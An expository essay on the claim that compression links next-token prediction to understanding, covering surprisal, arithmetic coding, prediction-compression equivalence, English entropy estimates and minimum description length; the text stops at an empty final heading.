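# Compression as a route from next-token prediction to understanding

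## The argument from next-token prediction to understanding

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of a word. Developers train the network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, by adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually follow. In a talk transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, described this as training a big network to guess the next word from the previous words as accurately as possible.

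Training on next-token prediction has no separate target for facts, reasoning or meaning. Yet models first trained this way now answer exam questions, write software and prove theorems, and some researchers think data compression explains why. They argue that a good predictor of text is also a good compressor, and that a model cannot compress text very far without learning what makes it predictable, which includes a good deal about the world.

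### Surprisal, prediction loss and perplexity

Suppose a model reads the sentence "The kettle boiled over." one token at a time, with the full stop as a separate token. The probabilities below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as for a real model.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| kettle | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| boiled | 1/4 | 2 bits |
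| over | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| . | 1/2 | 1 bit |

Surprisal is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gave to the token that came next. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit. The five surprisals sum to 20 bits, which is also the surprisal of the whole sentence, because the five probabilities multiply to 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

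The average surprisal per token, 4 bits in this case, is the prediction loss, which the technical literature also calls cross-entropy or log loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so 2⁴ = 16. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. (Researchers often use natural logarithms, with e in place of 2, and the perplexity comes out the same.)

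Suppose the previous sentence was about making tea. A model that can use this might give "kettle" a probability of 1/32 instead, which takes 5 bits to encode. The total drops to 15 bits, the loss to 3 and the perplexity to 8. Training amounts to a search for weights that produce reductions like this across the whole corpus.

### Compression and regularities

Lossless compression, such as a zip program performs, shortens a file so that a decoder can restore the exact original. The kettle sentence takes up 184 bits when stored at 8 bits per character. Arithmetic coding can use the first model's probabilities to compress it to about 20 bits, provided that the decoder has the same model.

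Lossy compression, the kind used in JPEG photographs, recovers only an approximation of the original. Princeton's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* treats a trained language model as a lossy compression of its training data, from which the model can approximately reconstruct that data and also generalize beyond it. So "language models compress the internet" can mean either that a model's predictions would let someone store text in a smaller file, or that its weights hold an approximate copy of the training text. The argument from compression to understanding uses the first, lossless sense, but people who make it often switch to the second.

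A file is compressible if it has regularity, meaning a pattern that allows a description shorter than the data. A thousand repetitions of "ab" have a very short description, but a thousand coin tosses almost certainly don't. Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician who works on the lengths of computer programs, describes the limiting case in *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, where he explains that a program that prints random output has to be as long as the output. Most files are close to this limit, because there are far fewer short files than long ones. No compressor can shorten as many as one in 500 files of a given length by ten bits or more. A compressor can do well on English because English text, unlike most files, has a lot of regularity.

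The definition of a regularity is broad. It includes the tendency of "u" to follow "q", the agreement of verbs with their subjects, and the fact that kettles boil and bicycles don't. It also includes a speech that appears word for word on ten thousand web pages. The most efficient way to exploit that repetition is to store the speech once and copy it when needed.

### The argument in five premises

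With these terms in place, the argument looks like this.

1. Training lowers a model's prediction loss.
2. A model with a lower prediction loss is a better compressor of text.
3. A compressor can shorten text far only by capturing regularities in it.
4. Many of those regularities are facts about the world that the text describes.
5. Capturing such regularities is understanding, or a large part of it.

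If all five hold, a model that gets good enough at predicting the next token comes to understand something of what the text is about.

The premises are different kinds of claim and need different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 can be tested by measuring a model's loss, but the result depends on the text used. A model can reach a low loss on its training text by storing passages in its weights and reproducing them word for word, so evidence of generalization has to come from a low loss on text outside the training set. Premise 2 is mathematical and about as secure as anything in the subject, except that it leaves out the size of the model. If the weights have to be sent along with the compressed file, their size may cancel out the savings.

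Premise 3 looks true by the definition of a regularity, but that definition is broad. A model can compress text a lot by learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases, or by copying verbatim, without learning any facts about kettles. A falling loss doesn't show which of these things the model has learned. To support premise 4, researchers have to examine the internals of trained models, or test them, and find that they have learned facts about the world in particular. Premise 5 is different, because no measurement of loss could settle what understanding is. Not all philosophers who have discussed the premise accept it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, hold that compression accompanies understanding but is not the same thing.

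### Who has held it, and in what form

The argument has versions that differ a lot in strength, though people often speak of it as a single old idea. Most of the people usually cited for it asserted only part of it.

Chaitin (2002), in *On the intelligibility of the universe*, argued that comprehension is compression, meaning the explanation of many facts from few theoretical assumptions. On his account, a theory is a computer program that calculates the observations, and the shorter the program, the better the theory. Chaitin (2005), in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, wrote, "Understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" The reasoning goes back to Leibniz, who pointed out in 1686 that some equation passes through any finite set of points, however haphazard, so finding a law is an achievement only if the law is simpler than the points. Chaitin likewise doesn't count a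 program that merely prints out the facts as a theory, because it is as long as the facts.

This is premise 5 in its strongest form, but Chaitin made the claim about scientific and mathematical theories, which people write down and teach. His standard is also stricter than the one usually applied to language models, because he scores only the length of the program, which prediction loss doesn't count.

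Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of machine intelligence in 1999, and Marcus Hutter launched a prize for compressing Wikipedia text in 2006. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) places both in a line of work that begins with Claude Shannon's 1948 coding theory. According to the host's introduction of Hutter in Swell AI's *Transcript for #75*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, the prize is based on the idea that the ability to compress well is closely related to intelligence. Mahoney and Hutter's proposal to measure intelligence through compression is much weaker than Chaitin's identity claim, because a test can track intelligence without being what intelligence consists of.

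Jack Rae, an OpenAI researcher who had led DeepMind's language-model group, applied the idea to current models in a February 2023 talk called "Compression for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's). In the abstract, which Fu (2023) circulated in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, Rae proposed that large models are beginning to confirm a hypothesis from more than 70 years ago that statistical models learn more fundamental and general capabilities from their source data when they compress it better. He also said he would discuss limitations that might persist as models approach optimal compression.

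Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes to Rae the stronger claim that compression is a synonym for intelligence. Ren reports that Rae measured compression by the area under the training loss curve, so a model that learns faster counts as a better compressor. Experiments could refute the weaker claim that better compressors acquire more general capabilities, but they could hardly refute the claim that compression and intelligence mean the same thing. Ren describes the further step, that better compression implies deeper understanding, as a long-standing belief in machine learning.

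Sutskever is the one who has asserted the whole chain, most fully in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he recalls that OpenAI started with the idea of learning from unlabelled data through compression: "If you compress the data really well you must extract all the hidden secrets". He was encouraged when his colleagues trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found inside it a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. He also described text as "a projection of the world", a phrase that NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) also picked out, and said that a network which predicts text accurately learns a representation of the process that produced the text. As one example, he said that a network that has read only text can still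 tell that red is closer to orange than to blue, because information about how things look leaks slowly into what people write.

Sutskever used a detective novel to explain why prediction should require understanding. The novel is long and full of characters, events and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and begins to name the person who committed the crime. The task is to predict the next word, which is that person's name. Sutskever said that as a network gets better at predicting words like this one, its understanding of the text keeps increasing.

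It's a persuasive story, because for that one word there seems to be no way to do well except by working out who did it. But consider what the word is worth. With eight suspects, a model that knows only the cast list pays 3 bits for the name. A model that has followed the clues and is 90% sure of the culprit pays about 0.15. In a novel of 100,000 tokens the difference lowers the average loss by roughly 0.00003 bits per token, which nobody would notice in a headline figure. So a low average loss is poor evidence that a model can solve mysteries, and one would have to look at the loss on the name itself. (The other side of this is that a training corpus contains an enormous number of such words, at the ends of proofs, sums, diagnoses and quarrels, and together they may be worth a lot.)

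A model can also predict the culprit's name without deducing it. If it has learned how rarely the obvious suspect in detective fiction is guilty, it will do better than guessing a character at random, even if it follows none of the clues. If the novel is famous, the training text probably includes it, along with several reviews that give away the ending. The story shows that understanding would be sufficient for a good prediction, but the argument needs the converse, that a good prediction requires understanding. This holds only where such shortcuts are unavailable.

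Sutskever put the argument most boldly in Patel's 2023 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, where he said that a network that predicts the next token well must "understand the underlying reality" that produced the text. He was answering the objection that a system that imitates people can never surpass them. He replied that a good enough predictor would have learned from ordinary people's writing what makes people behave as they do, and could then extrapolate to a person wiser than any who exists.

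His lecture "An Observation on Generalization", from August 2023, is the one that later papers tend to cite, and it is more cautious. The machine transcript in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* has him asking why training on unlabelled data should help with some other task that one actually cares about. He imagines two files, X and Y, and a very good compressor C. Compressing the two files joined together should take no more room than compressing them separately:

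|C(XY)| ≤ |C(X)| + |C(Y)|

When a compressor saves space by compressing X and Y together rather than separately, the saving comes from structure they share. Suppose X is a large body of unlabelled text and Y is the data for the task. A compressor that finds all the shared structure has gained as much from X as possible. Its user has no missed opportunity to regret, even if X turns out to be useless and the compressor gains nothing from it.

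The lecture's conclusion is about transfer from one body of data to another, and Sutskever did not extend it to understanding. He mentioned that the full compressed size includes the compressed size of the model's parameters. He also granted that one can explain at least some of what GPT models do without compression, since they learn which text tends to follow which on the internet, and a repeating pattern in a document will probably continue. For more direct support, he turned to networks that OpenAI had trained to predict the next pixel in an image. The networks that predicted pixels better also had internal representations from which a simple classifier could better identify what was in the image.

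The argument is still in circulation. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) calls "compression measures understanding" a classical idea and credits Sutskever's lecture with popularizing a sharper, operational reading, in which a model that gives data a higher probability also gives it a shorter code. That reading stays within premise 2. In a second interview, which Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025, Sutskever said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This doesn't contradict what he said in 2023, because a model might understand a good deal and still generalize worse than a person. But it does make it harder to infer understanding directly from a low prediction loss.

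The strength of the argument depends on two questions. The first is whether the compression that language models achieve rules out rote storage, so that they must have captured regularities that carry over to new text. If they have, the second is whether compressing text well is sufficient for understanding.

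## How a predictor becomes a compressor, and a compressor a predictor

Both questions presuppose premise 2, that a model with a lower prediction loss is a better compressor. The premise rests on a theorem that gives a lower bound on the length of any compressed message, and on an algorithm that turns a model's predictions into a file at most 2 bits longer than the model's total surprisal. The common claim that prediction and compression are the same thing also requires the converse, which holds for some compressors but, if a standard assumption in cryptography is right, fails badly for others.

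### The limit on compression

Suppose a weather station sends one report a day. Half of its reports are "rain", a quarter are "cloud", and "sun" and "snow" make up an eighth each. Two bits per report would distinguish the four, but the station can use fewer on average by sending 0 for rain, 10 for cloud, 110 for sun and 111 for snow. The average report then takes ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. The receiver can still split a run such as 010110 into rain, cloud and sun because the code is prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another.

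The length of each codeword here equals the surprisal of its report for a forecaster who gives every report its true probability. That forecaster's average surprisal is the entropy of the source, written H, which is also 1.75 bits here. No prefix-free code can have an expected length below H. This result is the source coding theorem, which goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

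The proof shows how codes are related to predictions. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and write the results as 0s and 1s, the chance that the string starts with a particular codeword of length ℓ is 2^−ℓ. The string can't start with two codewords of a prefix-free code, so these chances add up to at most 1. The lengths of a code therefore work as a set of probabilities, one for each message, and the expected length of the code is the average surprisal of a forecaster who uses them. By a standard inequality, no forecaster has a lower average surprisal than one who uses the true probabilities. That forecaster's average surprisal is the entropy, so the expected length can't be lower than the entropy.

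### Arithmetic coding

The station's code reaches the floor only because its probabilities are powers of 2. A language model might give a token a probability of 0.99, for a surprisal of about 0.0145 bits, but no codeword is shorter than one bit. Huffman coding has this problem because it gives each symbol its own codeword. *Stream Codes* points out that it approaches the optimum only when the probabilities are close to powers of 2. Arithmetic coding avoids the problem by using a single codeword for the entire message.

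Suppose an encoder is compressing the message "bac", written in an alphabet of a, b and c. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the symbols in alphabetical order, in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part for the symbol that actually comes next, then divides that part using the model's new probabilities, and so on. The example below uses invented probabilities to show how the interval shrinks.

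| Text so far | Probabilities of a, b and c | Next symbol | Interval kept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | b | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | a | 0.5 to 0.68 | 0.18 |
| ba | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | c | 0.554 to 0.68 | 0.126 |

The final width is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7, which is the probability the model assigned to the whole message. More likely messages get wider intervals.

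To turn the interval into bits, the encoder repeatedly halves the range from 0 to 1, writing 0 when it keeps the lower half and 1 when it keeps the upper. Writing 1 leaves 0.5 to 1, then 10 leaves 0.5 to 0.75, and 100 leaves 0.5 to 0.625. Adding a final 1 leaves 0.5625 to 0.625, which lies entirely inside the message's interval, so the encoder stops with 1001 as the code for "bac".

The decoder runs the same model. It reads 1001 as the number 0.5625, which lies between 0.5 and 0.8, so the first symbol is b. It then divides that interval using the model's probabilities after "b" and finds 0.5625 in the part for a. After "ba", the parts run from 0.5 to 0.518, from 0.518 to 0.554 and from 0.554 to 0.68. The number is in the last of these, so the third symbol is c. (The decoder also has to know where to stop, either from a stated length or from an end-of-message symbol that the model predicts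 like any other.)

The surprisal of "bac" is log₂(1/0.126), or about 2.99 bits, and its code is 4 bits long. In general, the encoder can round the message's surprisal up to a whole number, add 1, and halve the range that many times. The pieces are then at most half as wide as the message's interval, so the piece that contains the interval's midpoint must fit inside the interval. Rounding up adds less than 1 bit and the extra halving adds 1, so the code is never more than 2 bits longer than the summed surprisal.

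Those 2 bits apply once to the whole message, however long it is. The kettle sentence, with its surprisal of 20 bits, takes at most 22. A thousand tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, take 16 bits in total, while a code with a separate codeword for each token would need at least 1,000.

This works only if the encoder and the decoder compute identical probabilities. Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, used this requirement to answer the objection that people understand language well but compress it badly. People can tell a likely sentence from an unlikely one, which he considers the hard part. But while a computer can repeat its calculation exactly, no two people agree exactly on the probabilities, and one person's probabilities shift from day to day, so a human decoder would soon produce the wrong text.

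### What a wrong prediction costs

Real models don't have the true probabilities. Write D(x) for the true probability of a message x and M(x) for the probability that a model gives it. Averaging over the messages that the source actually produces,

expected length ≤ average of log₂ 1/M(x) + 2

= average of log₂ 1/D(x) + average of log₂ D(x)/M(x) + 2

= H(D) + KL(D‖M) + 2

The first term is the entropy of the source, which no model can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the model's excess loss over a forecaster with the true probabilities. It is zero if the model is exactly right and positive otherwise. If a model of the weather station gives each of the four reports a probability of 1/4, every report takes 2 bits, compared with an average of 1.75 bits under the true probabilities, so the KL divergence is 0.25 bits.

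This proves premise 2. When training lowers the loss by 0.1 bits per token, a text of a million tokens takes 100,000 fewer bits, give or take 2. That saving applies to the text used to measure the loss and may not hold for other data. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) reports that small networks trained on Wikipedia compressed further Wikipedia text well but made images and sound recordings larger. The proof also leaves out the size of the model.

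A measured loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the model's excess over it, and for real text nobody knows how much each contributes. A model with a loss of 1 bit per character could be close to the best possible predictor or far from it.

### Predicting with a compressor

The proof of the source coding theorem already turned code lengths into probabilities, and the same idea turns a compressor into a predictor. The predictor compresses the text so far, then compresses it again with each candidate next symbol added. It gives a candidate that lengthens the compressed file by k bits a weight of 2^−k, then scales the weights to sum to 1. For example, if "The kettle" compresses to 80 bits, "The kettle boiled" to 83 and "The kettle barked" to 90, the weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024, so "boiled" is 128 times as likely as "barked".

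Delétang and colleagues tried this with gzip, a common compression program, and compared it with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model trained mainly on text. For each row of a 500-pixel-wide image, they gave both systems the left half and had them generate the right half one pixel at a time. Chinchilla's continuations looked roughly right at first and then degraded as errors built up, while gzip's were much noisier.

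This is partly because gzip compresses such data less well, and long codes imply poor probabilities. But converting gzip into a predictor also adds errors. gzip saves space by replacing repeated strings with short references, so the saving appears once a whole string is in place. A method that tests one byte at a time can miss a likely continuation several bytes long, as Delétang and colleagues acknowledge.

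Code lengths are also whole numbers of bits, so the weights are always powers of 2. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) gives the example of a source that produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. The best ratio that powers of 2 allow is 2 to 1, and the mismatch wastes about 0.014 bits per symbol. Over a million symbols that is 14,000 bits, whereas arithmetic coding wastes at most 2 bits on a message of any length.

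### Compressors that preserve order

The rounding errors pile up because the conversion starts over at each symbol. One could instead use the compressor's code lengths only for complete messages, giving each message x a probability of 2^−ℓ(x), where ℓ(x) is the length of its code. These probabilities are as good as the compressor. But predicting the next token from them requires adding up the probabilities of every message that continues the text with "boiled", then every message that continues it with "barked", and so on. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens remaining, there are about 10^470 continuations.

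Mazor and colleagues found a shortcut for monotone compressors, which preserve dictionary order. If one message comes before another alphabetically, its code also comes before the other's. Arithmetic coding has this property because it lays out the symbols' intervals in alphabetical order. In the example above, every message that starts with a has a code starting with 0, and every message that starts with c has a code starting with 11.

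Their construction feeds random coin flips to the decompressor. As soon as the flips so far form a valid codeword, the decompressor outputs the corresponding message. A message with a code of length ℓ comes out with a probability of at least 2^−ℓ, since it appears whenever the flips begin with its code. (If the flips never form a codeword, the procedure picks a neighbouring message in the order, which can only raise that message's probability.)

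All the messages that begin "The kettle b" sit next to each other in dictionary order. Since the compressor preserves order, the strings of coin flips that produce them are also adjacent. A program can find the two ends of this block by binary search, checking the middle of the range and discarding the wrong half each time. The width of the block is the probability that a message begins "The kettle b". Dividing the width for a beginning with one more token by this width gives the probability of that token. The number of steps grows with the length of the message, and the program never has to list the 10^470 continuations.

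The theorem covers efficient predictors and compressors, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the message length. An efficient predictor whose expected loss on a whole message is within δ bits of the entropy yields an efficient monotone compressor within δ + 2 bits. Conversely, an efficient monotone compressor within δ bits of the entropy yields an efficient predictor within δ bits. So prediction and monotone compression are equivalent, except for the 2 bits that arithmetic coding adds.

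### Where the equivalence breaks down

Without monotonicity, whether the converse holds depends on cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, but modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which expand a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips.

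Mazor and colleagues use a generator that doubles the length of its seed. Their source picks a random seed of, say, 1,000 bits, writes out the 2,000 bits that the generator makes from it, and then writes the seed. The message has 3,000 bits but an entropy of only 1,000, because the seed determines everything else. A compressor can reach the entropy exactly by keeping only the seed, from which the decoder regenerates the first 2,000 bits.

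An efficient predictor reading from left to right reads the 2,000 generated bits before the seed. If it could predict them noticeably better than chance, it could be used to distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which by assumption no efficient test can do. Its loss on the first part is therefore close to 2,000 bits, however well it predicts the seed. For long enough seeds, every efficient predictor has an excess loss of at least nearly the full length of the seed, while the compressor has no excess.

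The difficulty comes entirely from the order of the message. If the seed came first, an ordinary program could use 1,000 bits to encode it and then predict everything after it with certainty. A similar problem arises when a text gives a 600-digit number followed by its two prime factors. A compressor can leave out the number, since the decoder can multiply the factors to recover it. A left-to-right predictor has to predict the 600 digits before it sees the factors.

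In the other direction, Mazor and colleagues prove that if one-way functions don't exist, even in a slightly weaker form, then any efficient compressor of a source that can be efficiently sampled can be turned into a predictor that is nearly as good. Whether prediction is equivalent to all compression or only to the monotone kind therefore depends on whether such functions exist. This is an open question, but most cryptographers expect that they do, which would limit the equivalence to monotone compression.

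This doesn't undermine the argument from compression to understanding, because premise 2 only requires predictors to make good compressors. In practice, the best text compressors already contain a predictor, and Mahoney noted in 2006 that the leading families all used arithmetic coding. The result is a bigger problem for the slogan that prediction and compression are the same thing. By Chaitin's standard, the seed and the generator form an excellent theory of the message, since they are a short program that calculates it. But someone reading from the beginning can't use that theory until the message is nearly over.

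### A short description that nobody can find

In the cryptographic source, the short description at least appears in the message, but Mahoney describes a file in which it doesn't. The file is a billion zero bytes encrypted with AES-256, a standard encryption method, using the key "foobar". That sentence describes the file almost completely, and a short program could produce it. To anyone without the key, the file looks like a billion random bytes, so a compressor could shorten it only by guessing the key or breaking AES.

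A language model reading the file would have a loss of about 8 bits per byte, the same as for pure noise. An observer who used the loss to measure the file's information would overestimate it by a factor of millions. So a low loss can show that a text has regularities, but a high loss can't rule them out. Every file has a definite Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, but no program can compute that length in general.

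Someone who thought to try common words would soon find the password "foobar", but the bytes contain no sign that there is a key to find.

### How far English can be compressed

English is more promising because people predict it well, so its regularities must be possible to find. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon (1951) tried to measure how predictable it is. He began with frequency tables. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. Accounting for letter frequencies reduces this to 4.14, and knowing the previous letter reduces it to 3.56. A table of word frequencies gave 2.62 bits per letter. No table can cover every possible run of 100 letters, so Shannon turned to a human subject, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language implicitly knows an enormous amount about its statistics.

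In Shannon's experiment, the subject saw a text up to some point and guessed the next character, one of the 26 letters or a space, until the guess was right. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject got 79 on the first guess and 8 on the second. Shannon then replaced each character with the number of guesses it took, which produced a string of mostly 1s. The string contains the same information as the passage, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn it back into English. This method compresses text using a person's predictions, where arithmetic coding uses a model's.

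The guess counts don't determine the entropy, because they don't show how confident the subject was. Suppose a subject is right the first time on 80% of characters and the second time on the rest. She might be 80% sure of every character, in which case the entropy is 0.72 bits. Or she might be certain of 60% of the characters and evenly torn between two options for the other 40%, in which case it is 0.4 bits. Shannon proved bounds that cover all such possibilities. If qᵢ is the fraction of characters that take i guesses, then

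Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy per character ≤ Σ qᵢ log₂ 1/qᵢ

The bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character for passages from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*, with about 100 characters of context. Strictly, the lower bound requires a subject who guesses in the ideal order, but Shannon argued from rough calculations that it would also hold for people.

These figures rest on very little data. Shannon had 100 predictions at each context length, and *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) reports that his only subject was his wife. Later repetitions with one to eight subjects gave upper bounds of 1.6 bits or more.

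In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced guesses with bets, which show the subject's confidence directly. The subject divides her capital among the 27 characters. The money on the correct one is multiplied by 27, and she loses the rest. If she puts a fraction b of her capital on the correct character, her capital is multiplied by 27b, so its growth over a passage reflects the probabilities she gave the actual text. If her capital grows about elevenfold per character, her average surprisal is 1.25 bits.

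Ren and colleagues report estimates of 1.29 to 1.90 bits from twelve subjects who bet on the Jefferson biography, and of 1.26 and 1.30 from two who bet on a psychology book. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, give Cover and King's upper bound for Shannon's text as 1.25. Mahoney suspects that the betting figures are too high because people overestimate the chance of rare events. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, he had computer models of known entropy play Shannon's guessing game to see where the true value tends to fall between the two bounds. He concluded that the entropy of English is 1.1 bits or less.

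Ren and colleagues ran the guessing game online with 683 people and sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and collected 172,954 predictions. They also tried the betting version, but most people gave up on it. Their lowest directly measured upper bound was 1.41 bits, with about 70 characters of context, and extrapolating to unlimited context gave 1.22. They found that an experiment may need around 1,000 predictions at each context length and that smaller samples tend to give values that are too low, which suggests that Shannon's 1.3 may be too low. However, they couldn't stop participants from looking up the sentences, which would have lowered their own estimate.

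Language models can play the same game with far more context, and they output the probabilities directly. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four models with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages. At 100 characters of context, the code length was within Shannon's bounds. This result is slightly stronger than it seems, because their alphabet had 93 characters, and Mahoney estimates that capitals and punctuation alone add about a quarter of a bit.

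In these measurements the code length was still falling at nearly 10,000 characters of context, whereas Shannon had thought that the entropy levels off at about 100. As the context grew, the models predicted a growing share of tokens with near certainty, which accounted for about half of the fall in their average uncertainty. The rest came from gradual improvement on other tokens. Scheibner and colleagues also trained one of the models themselves and saw that it learned to use nearby text quickly and distant text slowly.

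Scheibner and colleagues also counted pairs of characters directly, without any model, and found weak correlations between characters thousands of places apart. This suggests that the fall in code length isn't just a peculiarity of the models. The code length also kept falling on other kinds of prose, in a test set that included dated news articles, which makes it less likely that the fall came from web pages in the models' training data. Poetry took more bits per character than web pages or Wikipedia, and its code length seemed to reach a plateau, though they could not tell whether this was due to the nature of poetry or to how few poems the models had trained on.

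English has no single entropy against which to score a model. The figure depends on the genre and on how much of the text the predictor has already read, and with enough context it may be well below the often-quoted 1 bit per character. Scheibner and colleagues don't rule out an old conjecture that the entropy falls towards zero as the context grows without limit.

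## Minimum description length: counting the model as well as the data

A lower prediction loss gives a shorter file only if the receiver already has the model. This assumption makes compression easy to fake. Suppose someone stores all of English Wikipedia in a decompressor and programs it to print the text whenever it receives a single 1. Gigabytes of text now "compress" to one bit, but the programmer has found no regularity in them and has only moved the text from the file into the decompressor.

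The remedy is to add the length of the decompressor to the length of the compressed file, as the organizers of compression prizes do. A language model's weights are part of its decompressor and take up many gigabytes, so counting them could cancel the savings in file length.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The strictest way to do the accounting is to put everything into a single program that takes no input. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest such program that prints x:

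K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program, |p| is its length in bits, and U is a fixed programming language that can express any computation.

One could still cheat in the choice of U by inventing a language with a one-letter command that prints Wikipedia. But a program in any language A will run in any other language B if it comes with an interpreter, which has some fixed length c. So for every string, K in B is at most K in A plus c. If both languages are ordinary, c is small compared with a large corpus, but an interpreter for the rigged language would take gigabytes because it has to contain Wikipedia. The choice of language is harmless as long as it is made before seeing the data.

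No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a million-bit program could. A second program could then use it to check every string in order and print the first one with a complexity above two million bits. The second program would be only slightly longer than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than two million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist.

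With any working compressor, the size of the compressed file plus the size of the decompressor is an upper limit on K(x). There is no general way to show that a description is the shortest.

### Rissanen's principle

In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed a version that people can actually use, the minimum description length principle. Instead of searching through all programs, one settles on a family of models and a code for stating them. The best model M of the data D is then the one that minimizes

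L(M) + L(D given M)

In minimum description length, the first term is the number of bits needed to state the model, and the second is the total surprisal of the data under that model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle as a practical approximation of Kolmogorov complexity and a formal version of Occam's razor.

Suppose a coin has landed heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses, and we want to send the exact sequence. Here are three ways to do it.

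| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The coin lands heads 70% of the time | 7 | 881 | 888 |
| A list of all 1,000 results | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The list predicts every toss perfectly, so it ranks first on prediction loss alone. But its total description length is no better than the fair coin's, because storing the list takes as many bits as it saves on the data. The biased coin has the shortest total because the bias is a real regularity and takes only 7 bits to state to the nearest percent. Stating it to 30 bits would add 23 bits to the model and save almost nothing on the data.

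A description that states the model first and then the data is a two-part code. For a neural network with weights θ and a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, its length is

L(θ) + Σᵢ log₂ 1/p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, θ)

The sum is the training loss multiplied by the number of tokens. Ordinary training minimizes only that sum, with L(θ) left out.

### Charging the weights to one gigabyte

Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how compression results change when L(θ) is counted. They prepared three 1 GB files: English Wikipedia as of March 2006, patches of greyscale photographs, and recorded speech. They cut each file into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed every piece separately, using a language model to supply the probabilities for an arithmetic coder.

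When the weights are not counted, Chinchilla 70B, the largest of the models, compressed even images and speech better than the formats designed for them. In the abstract, its compressed size is 43.4% of the original for the photographs and 16.4% for the speech, while the results table in the final version has 48.0% and 21.0%. Both sets of figures are better than PNG's 58.5% on images and FLAC's 30.3% on sound.

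DeepMind trained Chinchilla on websites, books and code, so memorized photographs probably don't explain the result, though some web pages may have contained images encoded as text. Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to in-context learning, in which the model picks up patterns in a piece of data while processing it, with no change to its weights. The models failed to compress random bytes, which is what the theory requires, and Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, made the random data 3.2% longer.

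Llama 2 7B compressed the Wikipedia file to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip and 23.0% for LZMA2, the stronger method used in 7-Zip. But its weights take up 14 GB at 2 bytes each, and the file is only 1 GB. With the weights included, the compressed file is 1,408.9% of the original size. Compressing the weights barely helps. When Delétang and colleagues tried it on a smaller network, LZMA2 only reduced the weights to 89% of their original size.

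These figures depend heavily on file size, because the sender sends the weights only once. If Llama 2 kept compressing text of the same kind to 8.9% of its size, it would match LZMA2 at about 100 GB, where the 14.1 GB it saves over LZMA2 offsets the 14 GB of weights. A model with ten times as many weights would need around a terabyte. The 1,408.9% therefore shows that Llama 2 is a bad way to send one gigabyte, not that it has failed to find regularities.

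For a file of fixed size, though, there is a best size of model. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) compares 80 language models on recent text, without counting weights, and finds that the compression rate follows aPᵇ + c fairly closely, where P is the number of weights and b is negative. The fit accounts for 91.5% of the variation between models. The best rates are now very low (Gemma 4 31B, from Google, reached 6.0% in July 2026), but the curve flattens as models grow. With 2-byte weights and a file of N bytes, the full rate is

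aPᵇ + c + 2P/N

The first term falls more and more slowly as P grows, while the last term rises in proportion to P, so beyond some point a bigger model increases the total. Delétang and colleagues found this point with small networks they trained themselves, and it moved towards larger networks as the file grew.

### Smaller weights

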